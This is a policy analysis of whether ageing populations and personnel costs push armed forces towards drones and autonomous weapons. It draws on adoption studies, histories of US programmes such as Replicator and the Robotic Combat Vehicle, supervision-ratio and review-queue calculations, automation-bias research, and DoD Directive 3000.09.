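In a newer study, *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They found that regime type made no significant difference until 2010, but that from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones. They attribute this change to China, which had begun exporting the drones and made them easier to get, especially for non-democracies. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue them.

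This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that casualty-averse democracies drove the spread of armed drones in that period. It also shows that supply can matter more than a buyer's circumstances. A government short of soldiers may therefore want drones for years but get them only when a seller appears. In the data, the purchase would coincide with the seller's arrival, and the earlier shortage would seem unimportant.

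Both drone studies use threats, politics, status and access to explain which countries acquire drones. Neither includes the cost of soldiers or the size of the recruiting-age group among its main findings. Both also cover a period before ageing armies began planning for drones by the tens of thousands, so a shortage of recruits could matter more now.

### Firms in ageing countries

There is direct evidence that ageing is associated with automation among civilian employers. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. Firms described their recent innovations in their own words, and a language model used these descriptions to identify firms that had adopted AI, automation or robots in their production. It identified only 1,656 firms, or 1.9 percent.

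Nguyen measured ageing by the old-age dependency ratio, the number of older people relative to those of working age. When this ratio was 10 percentage points higher, a firm was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted the technology. Among 1,000 average firms, that would mean about 25 adopters instead of 19. Nguyen adjusted the estimate for national income, internet access, firm size, sector, region and year.

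Ageing could still simply reflect development, since people live longer in countries with good hospitals and firms there may also buy more robots. Nguyen therefore predicted each country's ageing from the ages of its population in 2000 and worldwide survival rates, which removes the effect of later differences in health. The link between ageing and adoption was stronger with this measure. Firms that spent more of their revenue on labour also responded more to ageing, as expected if they were trying to save labour.

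The result is a poor guide to Japan or South Korea because the estimates for advanced economies are imprecise. It is clearest in developing countries, large firms and manufacturing. Nguyen also measures whether firms adopted a technology, not how many workers it replaced. A firm could install a robot and hire more people, as the US Air Force did when its drones produced more video to watch.

Armies have weaker reasons than firms to respond to costs. A company that employs twice as many people as its rivals will lose customers, but an army can go decades without fighting, and a ministry doesn't go bankrupt. A company can also compare sales before and after it automates, whereas South Korea won't know whether 6,000 border guards with sensors are as effective as 22,000 without them until someone tries to cross the border.

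Opposition to savings can also come from outside the army. Japanese local governments are likely to resist the merger of regional commands because bases support the local economy and serve as disaster shelters. States, unlike companies, can also compel people to work for them at a low wage.

War can reverse these differences. An army losing soldiers it can't replace has a stronger incentive to adopt machines than almost any company, as Ukraine's shortage of infantry showed. Armies may therefore automate more slowly than firms in peacetime but faster in wartime, so a single estimate from civilian surveys won't be accurate for both.

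Ageing also makes it harder to pay for autonomous systems. Every NATO country had a birth rate too low to maintain its population in 2023, and CSIS's *Older and Wiser* (2024) warns that recruiting campaigns, retention bonuses and automation are all expensive. It cites a projection by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that pension spending among its NATO members will rise by a median of 2.5 percent of GDP, which is a larger share than Japan now spends on defence. Defence ministries have to compete with pensions for public money, whereas a company short of workers can borrow to buy a robot if it expects the robot to pay for itself.

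## Histories of weapons programmes: was cost the reason?

South Korea and Japan may be buying drones because they lack recruits, because they fear their neighbours, or both, and comparing countries can't show which. The reasons behind a single programme are easier to find, because the officials who ran it wrote memos, defended budgets and later gave interviews. In four well-known American programmes, fear of losing crews, the price of munitions and the preferences of the armed services explain the decisions better than the cost of soldiers does.

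### Reconstructing a decision

Political scientists use a method called *process tracing*, in which they reconstruct a decision step by step from documents and interviews, looking for the evidence each possible cause would have left. Price data can show that drones became cheaper before an air force bought them. Records of the decision can show whether decision-makers compared prices, which alternatives they rejected, and whether they calculated the savings only after deciding.

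| Possible reason | What the records should contain if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Cost of soldiers | Staffing comparisons from before the decision, and plans to cut posts |
| Casualties | Recent losses of crews, or missions that commanders thought too dangerous for people |
| Threat | A particular enemy whose strengths the system would offset |
| Doctrine | A plan for fighting that needs the system |
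| Industry | Companies that officials wanted to support, or that couldn't deliver |
| Service culture | Support where the system helps a service's favourite role, opposition where it competes |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that saving on staff was the main reason for a purchase. An early internal memo that lists the posts to be cut might exist in 60 percent of the cases where it was the main reason and in 10 percent of the others, so finding one would raise the probability to 86 percent. Officials call almost everything they buy "cost-effective", so a press release that uses the term might exist in 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. Finding one would raise the probability only to 53 percent.

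The method has weaknesses. Officials may remember their motives as better than they were, many of the documents are secret, and even a complete file explains only one decision.

### A knight for £32

In a 2023 article, the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleague Julia Macdonald argue that speed, range and precision rarely give a state a lasting advantage. They think a technology changes war permanently when it lowers either the economic cost of fighting or the political cost, such as public anger over taxes, conscription and deaths.

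One of their examples compares the cost of equipping medieval knights and archers. In the mid-thirteenth century a knight's equipment cost about £32, more than a foot archer earned in ten years. In the early fifteenth century a bowman could buy good weapons and armour for £1 6s 8d (about £1.33), so the knight's equipment cost about 24 times as much. The ratio is rough because the two prices are more than a century apart, but a ruler could clearly equip many more archers than knights for the same money.

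In the archers' case, however, cheap weapons let rulers field more soldiers rather than replace them. The example supports the view that cost matters in war, but it is a poor precedent for reducing the number of soldiers.

Hegseth has used the same piece of history. The team preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France eventually won the war.

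For a long war against a great power, Schneider and Macdonald favour large numbers of cheap, replaceable machines that work alongside crewed forces rather than taking their place. These machines would make the enemy use up its expensive missiles.

### What the American armed forces preferred

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald examine why the United States bought the uncrewed weapons it did, from torpedoes to the Reaper. They used process tracing and, according to Rhodes's review, drew on many documents and on interviews with officials, including Robert Work.

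At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the most important influence on what the military bought was service identity, meaning each armed service's idea of what it is and how it should fight. Two beliefs came next: that the right technology brings sudden, revolutionary gains in military power, and that Americans would support a war only if few Americans died in it. Schneider had learned the second as a young air force officer, but later found that research on public opinion only partly supported it.

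Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office for long-term strategy, spread the idea of military revolutions through a network of officers and scholars. Macdonald counts Work among the people Marshall influenced, so although Work's 2014 paper with Brimley emphasised rising pay, Work also had a reason unrelated to pay for wanting robots.

There is some unusually direct evidence that rivalry between the services influenced weapons programmes. Schneider, in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, quotes the rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán as saying that the air force called missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the army from getting them. In the 1970s the air force also resisted cruise missiles because it feared they would weaken the case for its new crewed bomber, the B-1.

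The overall ranking of causes in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* is less certain than these episodes. In a review, Hutto finds the causal process somewhat ambiguous, because wars often seem to drive decisions that the book credits to influential individuals. Rhodes thinks Schneider and Macdonald should have examined commanders' needs more closely. The Predator, for instance, could keep watch for longer than crewed aircraft could. Schneider and Macdonald also mainly compare identity with "capacity", meaning a military's money and technology, so their work is better evidence that service preferences matter than that soldiers' pay doesn't.

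The article and the book are compatible because one is mostly about what helps a state win a long war and the other about what a service buys beforehand. In peacetime, no enemy exploits a navy's mistake in buying the wrong weapon. As its budget shrank after the First World War, the US Navy gave torpedoes the lowest priority, below new aircraft, submarines and carriers. It entered the Second World War with a small stock of unreliable torpedoes and had to restart their development.

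In that case, a tight budget delayed an uncrewed weapon. Schneider finds that this is common, and that the services are more likely to cut emerging technologies when budgets are tight unless someone outside the services protects those technologies. Expensive soldiers could therefore slow automation by tightening budgets, as Cancian's account of the Navy and Air Force also suggests.

### Drones over Vietnam

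The US Air Force flew more than 4,000 missions in Vietnam with its Lightning Bug and Buffalo Hunter reconnaissance drones. The drones photographed anti-aircraft missile sites, checked bomb damage in bad weather and acted as decoys so that crewed aircraft could get through the defences.

In their 2023 article, Schneider and Macdonald attribute this investment to the need for dangerous reconnaissance and the wish to reduce American casualties as the war became harder to justify at home. By a rough calculation, if the Air Force had sent two-seat jets on 4,000 such missions and lost one jet per 50 missions, 160 airmen would have been killed, captured or in need of rescue. To avoid such losses, it would probably have flown far fewer missions and gone without many of the photographs.

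The drones kept people out of the most dangerous airspace but still required many people elsewhere. A crewed transport aircraft carried each drone into the air and released it, and a helicopter typically caught it as it descended by parachute.

The timing also counts against soldiers' pay as the reason. The United States flew these drones mostly while it still had a draft, which held down military pay. After the draft ended in 1973, the cost of each service member began a long rise. Yet Schneider reports that Reagan's large defence budgets in the 1980s improved precision munitions but cut uncrewed aircraft. If pay had been driving drone purchases, those purchases should have grown.

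The best explanation for the Vietnam drones is the wish to avoid casualties, which North Vietnam's air defences made urgent. Money may have been part of the appeal, because long training made pilots expensive even under the draft, but the saving came from losing fewer pilots rather than employing fewer.

### From a strike drone to a tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed on an American aircraft carrier. The Navy had planned to follow it with a drone for surveillance and attack. In its February 2016 budget request, the Navy instead asked for a tanker drone to refuel other aircraft in flight. Boeing won an $805 million contract in 2018 to develop the tanker, the MQ-25, and build the first four.

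The Navy had spent $1.4 billion on the X-47 by the time it cancelled the programme in 2016, according to *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, a Hoover Institution podcast by Schneider and Macdonald. They blame an "identity crisis", in which planners want one machine to do many possible future jobs and it becomes late and expensive as a result. The Global Hawk's costs rose partly for similar reasons.

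Service culture may explain why the Navy chose a tanker. A strike drone would have competed with fighter pilots for the main job of a carrier's aircraft, while a tanker helps those pilots fly farther. At the Hoover Institution, Macdonald said the Navy had the strongest identity of any service and that new technologies need a champion inside the service to overcome cultural resistance. Michael Horowitz, who had studied drone proliferation and then worked at the Pentagon, called the original strike drone a "potentially brilliant idea".

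But a Navy that cared only about efficiency might also have chosen the tanker. Navy officials estimated that at least a fifth of their carrier fighters' flights were for refuelling other aircraft. If a carrier had 40 fighters and used a quarter of their flights for refuelling, tanker drones that took over this work would free as many flights as ten more fighters could make. The Navy wouldn't have to buy those fighters or train pilots for them.

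A Navy study from before February 2016 that compared the two drones at equal cost would help decide between these explanations. If such a study favoured the strike drone and admirals ignored it, the case for culture would be strong. Without one, culture remains the more likely explanation for giving up the strike role, and the need for tankers explains why the Navy chose a tanker drone instead. Neither explanation depends on sailors' pay. With the tanker drone, the existing pilots would keep their jobs and fly more combat missions.

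### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army wanted its Robotic Combat Vehicle to scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and find the enemy first. In early trials each robot had two operators, one to drive it and one to control its sensors and gun. The army hoped that one soldier would eventually control several robots, but the first units would have needed at least as many people per robot as a small crewed vehicle does.

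The army's leaders mainly talked about protecting soldiers. In 2023 General Rainey promised that the army would "never again trade blood for first contact", according to the Hoover Institution podcast. In 2025 he said that introducing uncrewed systems might at first increase the number of people an army needs, although they would be farther from the enemy. This suggests that the programme was not meant to cut staff.

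In September 2023 the army gave four companies about $25 million in total to build prototypes. It stopped the programme in the spring of 2025, during a reorganisation that also ended purchases of the M10 Booker, a crewed light tank. Daniel Driscoll, the civilian head of the army, objected to paying about $3 million for a robot that a drone costing about $800 could destroy.

Even if only one such drone in 20 succeeded, the enemy would spend $16,000 to destroy the robot, or about half a percent of the robot's price. The same argument applies to many crewed vehicles, which can cost more and have soldiers inside, but not to robots cheap enough to lose.

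Cost helped to end this uncrewed programme. The army started it to avoid casualties and because its doctrine was to let machines meet the enemy first. The cost-exchange ratio best explains why the army stopped it, though Driscoll also had a whole reorganisation to defend and may have chosen his most striking example.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and forces. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists three purposes: to spread American combat power over many cheap machines, to make that power harder to target, and to force an enemy to use expensive interceptors against the machines. Officials also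 wanted to build up the American drone industry.

The list does not include saving soldiers' pay. More than two years after the launch, the Congressional Research Service still called the number of people needed to operate thousands of such machines an open issue for Congress. Planners who wanted to reduce staff would have had good reason to publish that number. Officials also said the machines would supplement large crewed systems, not replace them.

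The Pentagon asked to move $300 million into Replicator from other programmes in 2023, secured another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds of systems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified, and officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract.

The problems were largely with the products and their producers. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes systems that were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. Some were only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, which a force needs if it wants to use many machines without an operator for each.

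Service culture may also have contributed. Shortly before Replicator began, Schneider wrote that programmes shared between the services almost never won enough support inside them to last several budget years. Replicator was a shared programme, and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025, after 27 months. Because Schneider wrote this beforehand, it is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. But the technical failures could have ended Replicator even if every service had supported it, and its work continued under another name.

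### Larger budgets, same reasons

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget request rose steeply in 2026, took over Replicator. A senator said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026) that DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones, while the Drone Dominance programme concentrated on small first-person-view drones.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme began with a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). By September 2026 the Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 after a first competition and planned to buy about 60,000 more after a second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The aim is more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, 2026), so these two rounds would supply less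 than half. Shortages of parts had already slowed the first deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year for about $782 million. The announcement, in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), breaks the total down:

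| Type | Delivered |
|---|---|
| Systems for defence against drones | More than 24,000 |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 |
| Uncrewed boats and underwater vessels | More than 100 |

Attack drones and vessels made up only about 6 percent of the deliveries. The Pentagon said the low-cost systems would turn the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour. It presented them as alternatives to munitions that cost millions of dollars, so they replace missiles rather than soldiers.

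The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar purpose. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and a memo of 30 November 2026 also set a deadline of 4 December for telling the services how to create careers in robotics. When Hegseth announced the command, Vincent reports, he said the military needed career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The plan includes no commitment to shrink the force. It isn't evidence that the force will grow either, because these may be existing troops with new training.

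The budget also includes money for people. Oliverio divides the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for uncrewed systems in 2027 into $16.9 billion for buying them, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for autonomy that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for "institutional systems and personnel", which is almost as much as for autonomy.

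Threat and the cost-exchange ratio best explain why the United States started Replicator and its successors. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East added urgency. Industry best explains why deliveries have fallen short. The US case is strong evidence that costs push armed forces towards uncrewed systems, but these are the costs of weapons rather than people.

### Could the pressure be slow?

Personnel costs might still matter without appearing in the history of any one programme. If pay has already forced a navy to cut its crews, an admiral who asks for drones ten years later will talk about the enemy, because everybody will take the shortage of sailors for granted. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, came close to saying this in February 2025. He wanted autonomous systems to multiply combat power "without multiplying our manning requirements", according to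 the Hoover Institution podcast, but said they were not meant to replace warriors. Rhodes gives an older example, in which Americans at the start of the nineteenth century proposed naval mines to avoid needing a larger navy.

A slow influence like this is very hard to see in a few cases. For example, rising pay might increase a service's chance of choosing an uncrewed system from 50 to 55 percent each time it decides.

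| Decisions studied | Uncrewed choices expected without the pressure | With the pressure | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 110 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 16 |

Four histories are too few to detect this effect, and even 200 decisions would not be enough to confirm it. Adams's two centuries of data are better suited to finding it, but they can't be used to separate the effect of pay from that of other factors.

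The choice of cases probably makes pay look less important than it is. Historians and reporters write about programmes that failed, cost billions or changed how wars are fought, and rarely about a base that bought cameras because it couldn't afford another shift of guards. A fair test would need to include hundreds of such purchases and compare each base's staffing plan from before the purchase with the number of people working there years later.

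## Human oversight when operators are the scarce resource

When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two crew members, according to CSIS. A remotely operated aircraft would have made the rescue unnecessary, and a person could still have made every decision to attack. Protecting crews is therefore a reason to buy uncrewed aircraft, but not to let them choose targets. The economic argument for letting them choose targets concerns the people who control the aircraft from the ground.

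### When people cost more than drones

CSIS counts three to six people for each strike with a first-person-view drone in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Three people cost $331,000 a year and six cost $662,000, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a median enlisted member. If each drone costs $500, a crew of six costs more than its drones if it launches fewer than about four a day, and a crew of three does if it launches fewer than about two. These thresholds would be lower in Ukraine because Ukrainian soldiers cost less than American ones.

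A busy crew therefore still spends more on drones than on people. But payroll costs don't show how a shortage of pilots limits an army. With 60 trained pilots and one pilot per drone, an army can fly at most 60 drones at once, even if it has thousands in storage. If each pilot could oversee ten, it could fly 600. The cheaper and more plentiful drones become, the more an army gains from having each pilot oversee more of them.

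When each crew flies more drones, better software can reduce the pilot's work, but the engineer still has to fit an explosive to every drone, and the commander has more attacks to consider.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work between instructions and how long each instruction takes. A common version of the formula is

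fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up, as *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) explains.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 300 seconds before that drone needs help again, which is enough time to attend to ten others. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 300/30 + 1 = 11.

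| Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds (constant steering) | 30 seconds | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 300 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 |
| 300 seconds | 10 seconds | 31 |

Neglect time depends on both the machine and the level of performance the army will accept. If commanders tolerate drones that drift further off course, each drone can go longer without attention, and the fan-out rises without any improvement in the software. For an armed drone, the accepted level of performance includes the chance of attacking the wrong target.

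The formula also assumes that the operator returns to each machine at the right moment. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle, and their own model predicted that number better. The more the operator misjudged how long a robot could manage alone, the further the actual number fell below the maximum.

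In the example, an operator who doesn't trust the drones might check each one after 120 seconds instead of 300, reducing the fan-out to 5. An operator who trusts the drones too much would leave some unattended after they had started to fail.

The simulation study *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached the opposite conclusion, that the largest team one operator can manage equals or exceeds the usual fan-out estimate. The team could be larger partly because the robots worked alone for varying lengths of time and because of how the operator's visits were scheduled. A real operator has to guess which robot needs help, whereas a simulated one can follow a good schedule perfectly, so Perkins and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a military unit.

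If autonomy reduces the steering that drones need, their operator could still give each one as much attention by using the time saved to study its targets. But *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) already described a trend towards using that time to manage more robots, and an army short of pilots has an incentive to do the same.

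### Adding the approval of attacks

The fan-out calculation covers keeping the drones working. If a person must also approve each attack, the number of people needed for that task is

reviewers = drones × targets found per drone per minute × minutes per review

Suppose 20 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes. Together they find two a minute. If a person needs one minute to review each target, two people have to work without pause.

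In practice two reviewers would not be enough, because targets don't arrive at even intervals. Three drones may find something at once, and reviewers who are always busy never catch up. The table gives the average wait if targets appear at random and review times vary around one minute.

| Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit |
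| 3 | 67% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 5 seconds |

A commander with only one reviewer could fly fewer drones or cut each review to less than 30 seconds. With five-second reviews, one person working without pause could approve attacks for 120 drones. The equipment and orders could stay the same, and a person would still approve every attack.

### What experiments show about supervising many machines

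In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope when the number of drones changes. They recruited 34 members of the public online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. Each participant watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

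Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Participants did worse when the number rose by eight or more than when it stayed the same, and slightly better when it fell by eight or more. After small reductions, they tended to feel more burdened than if the number had not changed, as though the effort of the previous clip had carried over.

This matters for air defence, where an operator may watch an empty screen for hours before dozens of drones appear. An average supervision ratio could look safe even if the operator failed during the attack. The experiment can't show how badly operators would fail, since participants had no weapons, no training in the job and no reason to be afraid. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most of the monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. That work may be harder than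 spotting a missing dot, so 24 drones is neither a safe number for soldiers nor the most they could supervise.

Operators can get past the fan-out limit by directing a group as a whole instead of controlling each machine separately. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people had to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They got an average of 10 into the pen by teleoperation, and 20 when they worked through a helper robot that herded the agents much as a sheepdog would.

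Herding with the helper robot doubled what each person got done in a given time. The herding task resembles combat even less than the colour task does, because every agent belonged in the pen. A commander who directs a swarm this way decides where the group goes, but approving each drone's target is a separate task that the helper robot does not speed up.

### When the reviewer trusts the software

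A reviewer adds protection only by sometimes disagreeing with the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it *automation bias*.

In an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, 80 students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them. When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without it. Students with the computer also often followed a wrong prompt, even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

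A newer study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to the decision to attack. More than 500 people looked at images of enemies and civilians, identified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

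Neither study used trained soldiers, who might resist bad advice better. Participants also knew that nobody would die. On the other hand, they didn't have to keep up a pace of two targets a minute all night.

Suppose the software for the 20 drones finds 120 targets each hour and is wrong about six of them, or 5 percent. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets about one wrong attack through. A reviewer who has come to trust the software and catches only 20 percent lets about five through. The log would show a human approval for every attack in both cases.

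Careful people also make such mistakes without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. Ramos argues that people infer intent, such as whether a figure in a window is hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, while software only compares patterns.

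This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of attacks in city streets, but the case also shows that human approval does not always prevent mistakes. Every input agreed, so one more minute might not have changed the decision. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter. Requiring the same review everywhere would use operators' scarce attention in places where it prevents few mistakes.

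### Jammed links

Radio jamming gives armed forces a reason to use autonomous systems even if they have plenty of pilots. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of uncrewed systems. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the earth can cut this link, and a drone that depends on it may then crash or drift away.

How much human oversight an army gives up depends on when the drone loses its link to the pilot. A pilot may mark a truck, then lose the picture when the drone is 300 metres from it. If the drone can home in on the marked truck, a person has still chosen the target. This is called *autonomous terminal guidance*, and it may need only a module that costs far less than the drone. If jamming cuts the link 10 kilometres earlier, the pilot can't mark a target, so the army has to give up the attack or let the drone search for targets within limits that a person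 set before launch.

| When the link fails | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | Which target to attack, and whether to stop |
| After the pilot has marked a target | Which target to attack |
| Before the drone finds a target | The area, time and type of target |

Jamming and a shortage of pilots are separate problems. Jammers can't block the signal to a fibre-optic drone, because it travels through a cable, but each drone still needs a pilot. An army that wanted only to defeat jamming could buy more of these drones and accept the cable's weight and limited length, but one that wanted to use fewer pilots would prefer drones that steer themselves.

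Both sides in Ukraine use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, accepting the need for one pilot per drone to keep a working link. This suggests that jamming has mattered more than the cost of pilots. The shortage of pilots may still matter, because the cable was available before software could replace most of a pilot's work.

### What autonomy had done in Ukraine by late 2026

Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in an earlier paper, from 2025, that autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

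If that is right, terminal guidance reduces the number of pilots needed without raising the supervision ratio. A pilot who launches five drones a day would go from fewer than one hit a day to nearly four, while still choosing every target. The gain may be smaller in ordinary units. The Royal United Services Institute's failure rate of 60 to 80 percent implies that 20 to 40 percent of drones already hit without guidance, and the higher hit rates with guidance probably reflect good equipment and trained pilots.

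Going from terminal guidance to full autonomy may save much less, because the drones would already hit most of their targets. techletters projects that a high degree of autonomy could cut the material cost of each Russian soldier hit from about $900 to between $100 and $250, though probably not for long, since the enemy would expose fewer people. These figures exclude pay, so any savings from using fewer pilots would be additional.

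Evidence about drones that choose their own targets is thinner. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, but he has a commercial reason to make drones sound effective. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

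If each of the ten drones near Bakhmut had found one target, one person could have reviewed them all in ten minutes. Ukraine therefore probably didn't leave people out of that attack to save staff. Ars Technica called the attack a one-time test, which suggests that Ukraine wanted to find out whether the technology worked.

CSIS is inconsistent about how far the technology has spread. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true if the V2U can complete some attacks alone but needs help with others. Either way, remotely operated drones carried out far more attacks than autonomous ones.

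Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person must make the final decision to use lethal force. Terminal guidance meets that requirement when the pilot has marked the target. The Bakhmut attack, as Kokhanovskyy described it, would meet it only if the decision to launch counts as the final one. A policy that does not define the final decision would allow both kinds of attack.

### Does approval cost too much to keep?

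If piloting takes most of the labour, an army can automate the piloting and leave people to approve attacks. In a hypothetical unit, 20 drones are in the air, ten people prepare and repair them, and three people approve attacks. Each supervisor can handle 11 drones once the drones steer themselves.

| Task | One pilot per drone | Drones steer themselves, people approve | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
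| Steering | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Approving attacks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Preparation and repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **33** | **15** | **12** |

The unit saves 18 people by automating the steering and only three more by dropping human approval of attacks. So it can get most of the savings while a person still approves every attack.

Approval also costs little. At $110,400 a year and 2,000 working hours, a reviewer costs about 92 cents a minute, so three reviewers handling two targets a minute cost about $1.40 per target. They would pay for themselves if they stopped one $500 drone in 350 from hitting a decoy or a wreck, even without counting the value of any civilian lives saved.

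The pressure to drop approval grows as other work disappears, as it did in the hypothetical reconnaissance unit. The three reviewers make up 9 percent of the original drone unit and 20 percent of the smaller one, and they would be more than half of the people left if robots also took over preparation and repair. Larger swarms also increase this pressure, since 200 drones that find targets at the same rate need at least 20 reviewers.

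Delay is a more serious problem than pay. With three reviewers, an average target waits 27 seconds and then takes a minute to review. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 1.5 kilometres in those 87 seconds. A drone that can follow the truck loses 7 percent of a 20-minute flight, which is tolerable, but a gun defending a ship may have less than ten seconds to stop a missile.

Approval also needs a working link to the drone, at least until someone has chosen the target. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they can't contact the drone. Jamming and speed are therefore stronger reasons than labour costs for removing approval. Labour costs are more likely to shorten it, because a commander with too few reviewers can keep the procedure but rush it.

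That can happen with targeting software as well as drones. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Software that proposes hundreds of targets a day creates the same queue for human review as a drone swarm, even if crewed aircraft carry out the attacks.

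### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. In August, the official list, the U.S. Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still included the January 2023 version, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December.

That version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", set a minimum review time or maximum supervision ratio, or require a person to approve each attack. It also describes how to get approval for autonomous weapon systems, which by definition need no operator to select their targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nonetheless quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator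 has always been in the loop".

Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or get an operator's input. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need.

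Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

| Kind of weapon | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets |
| Defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Supervised by an operator, only against objects, for sudden or very large attacks |
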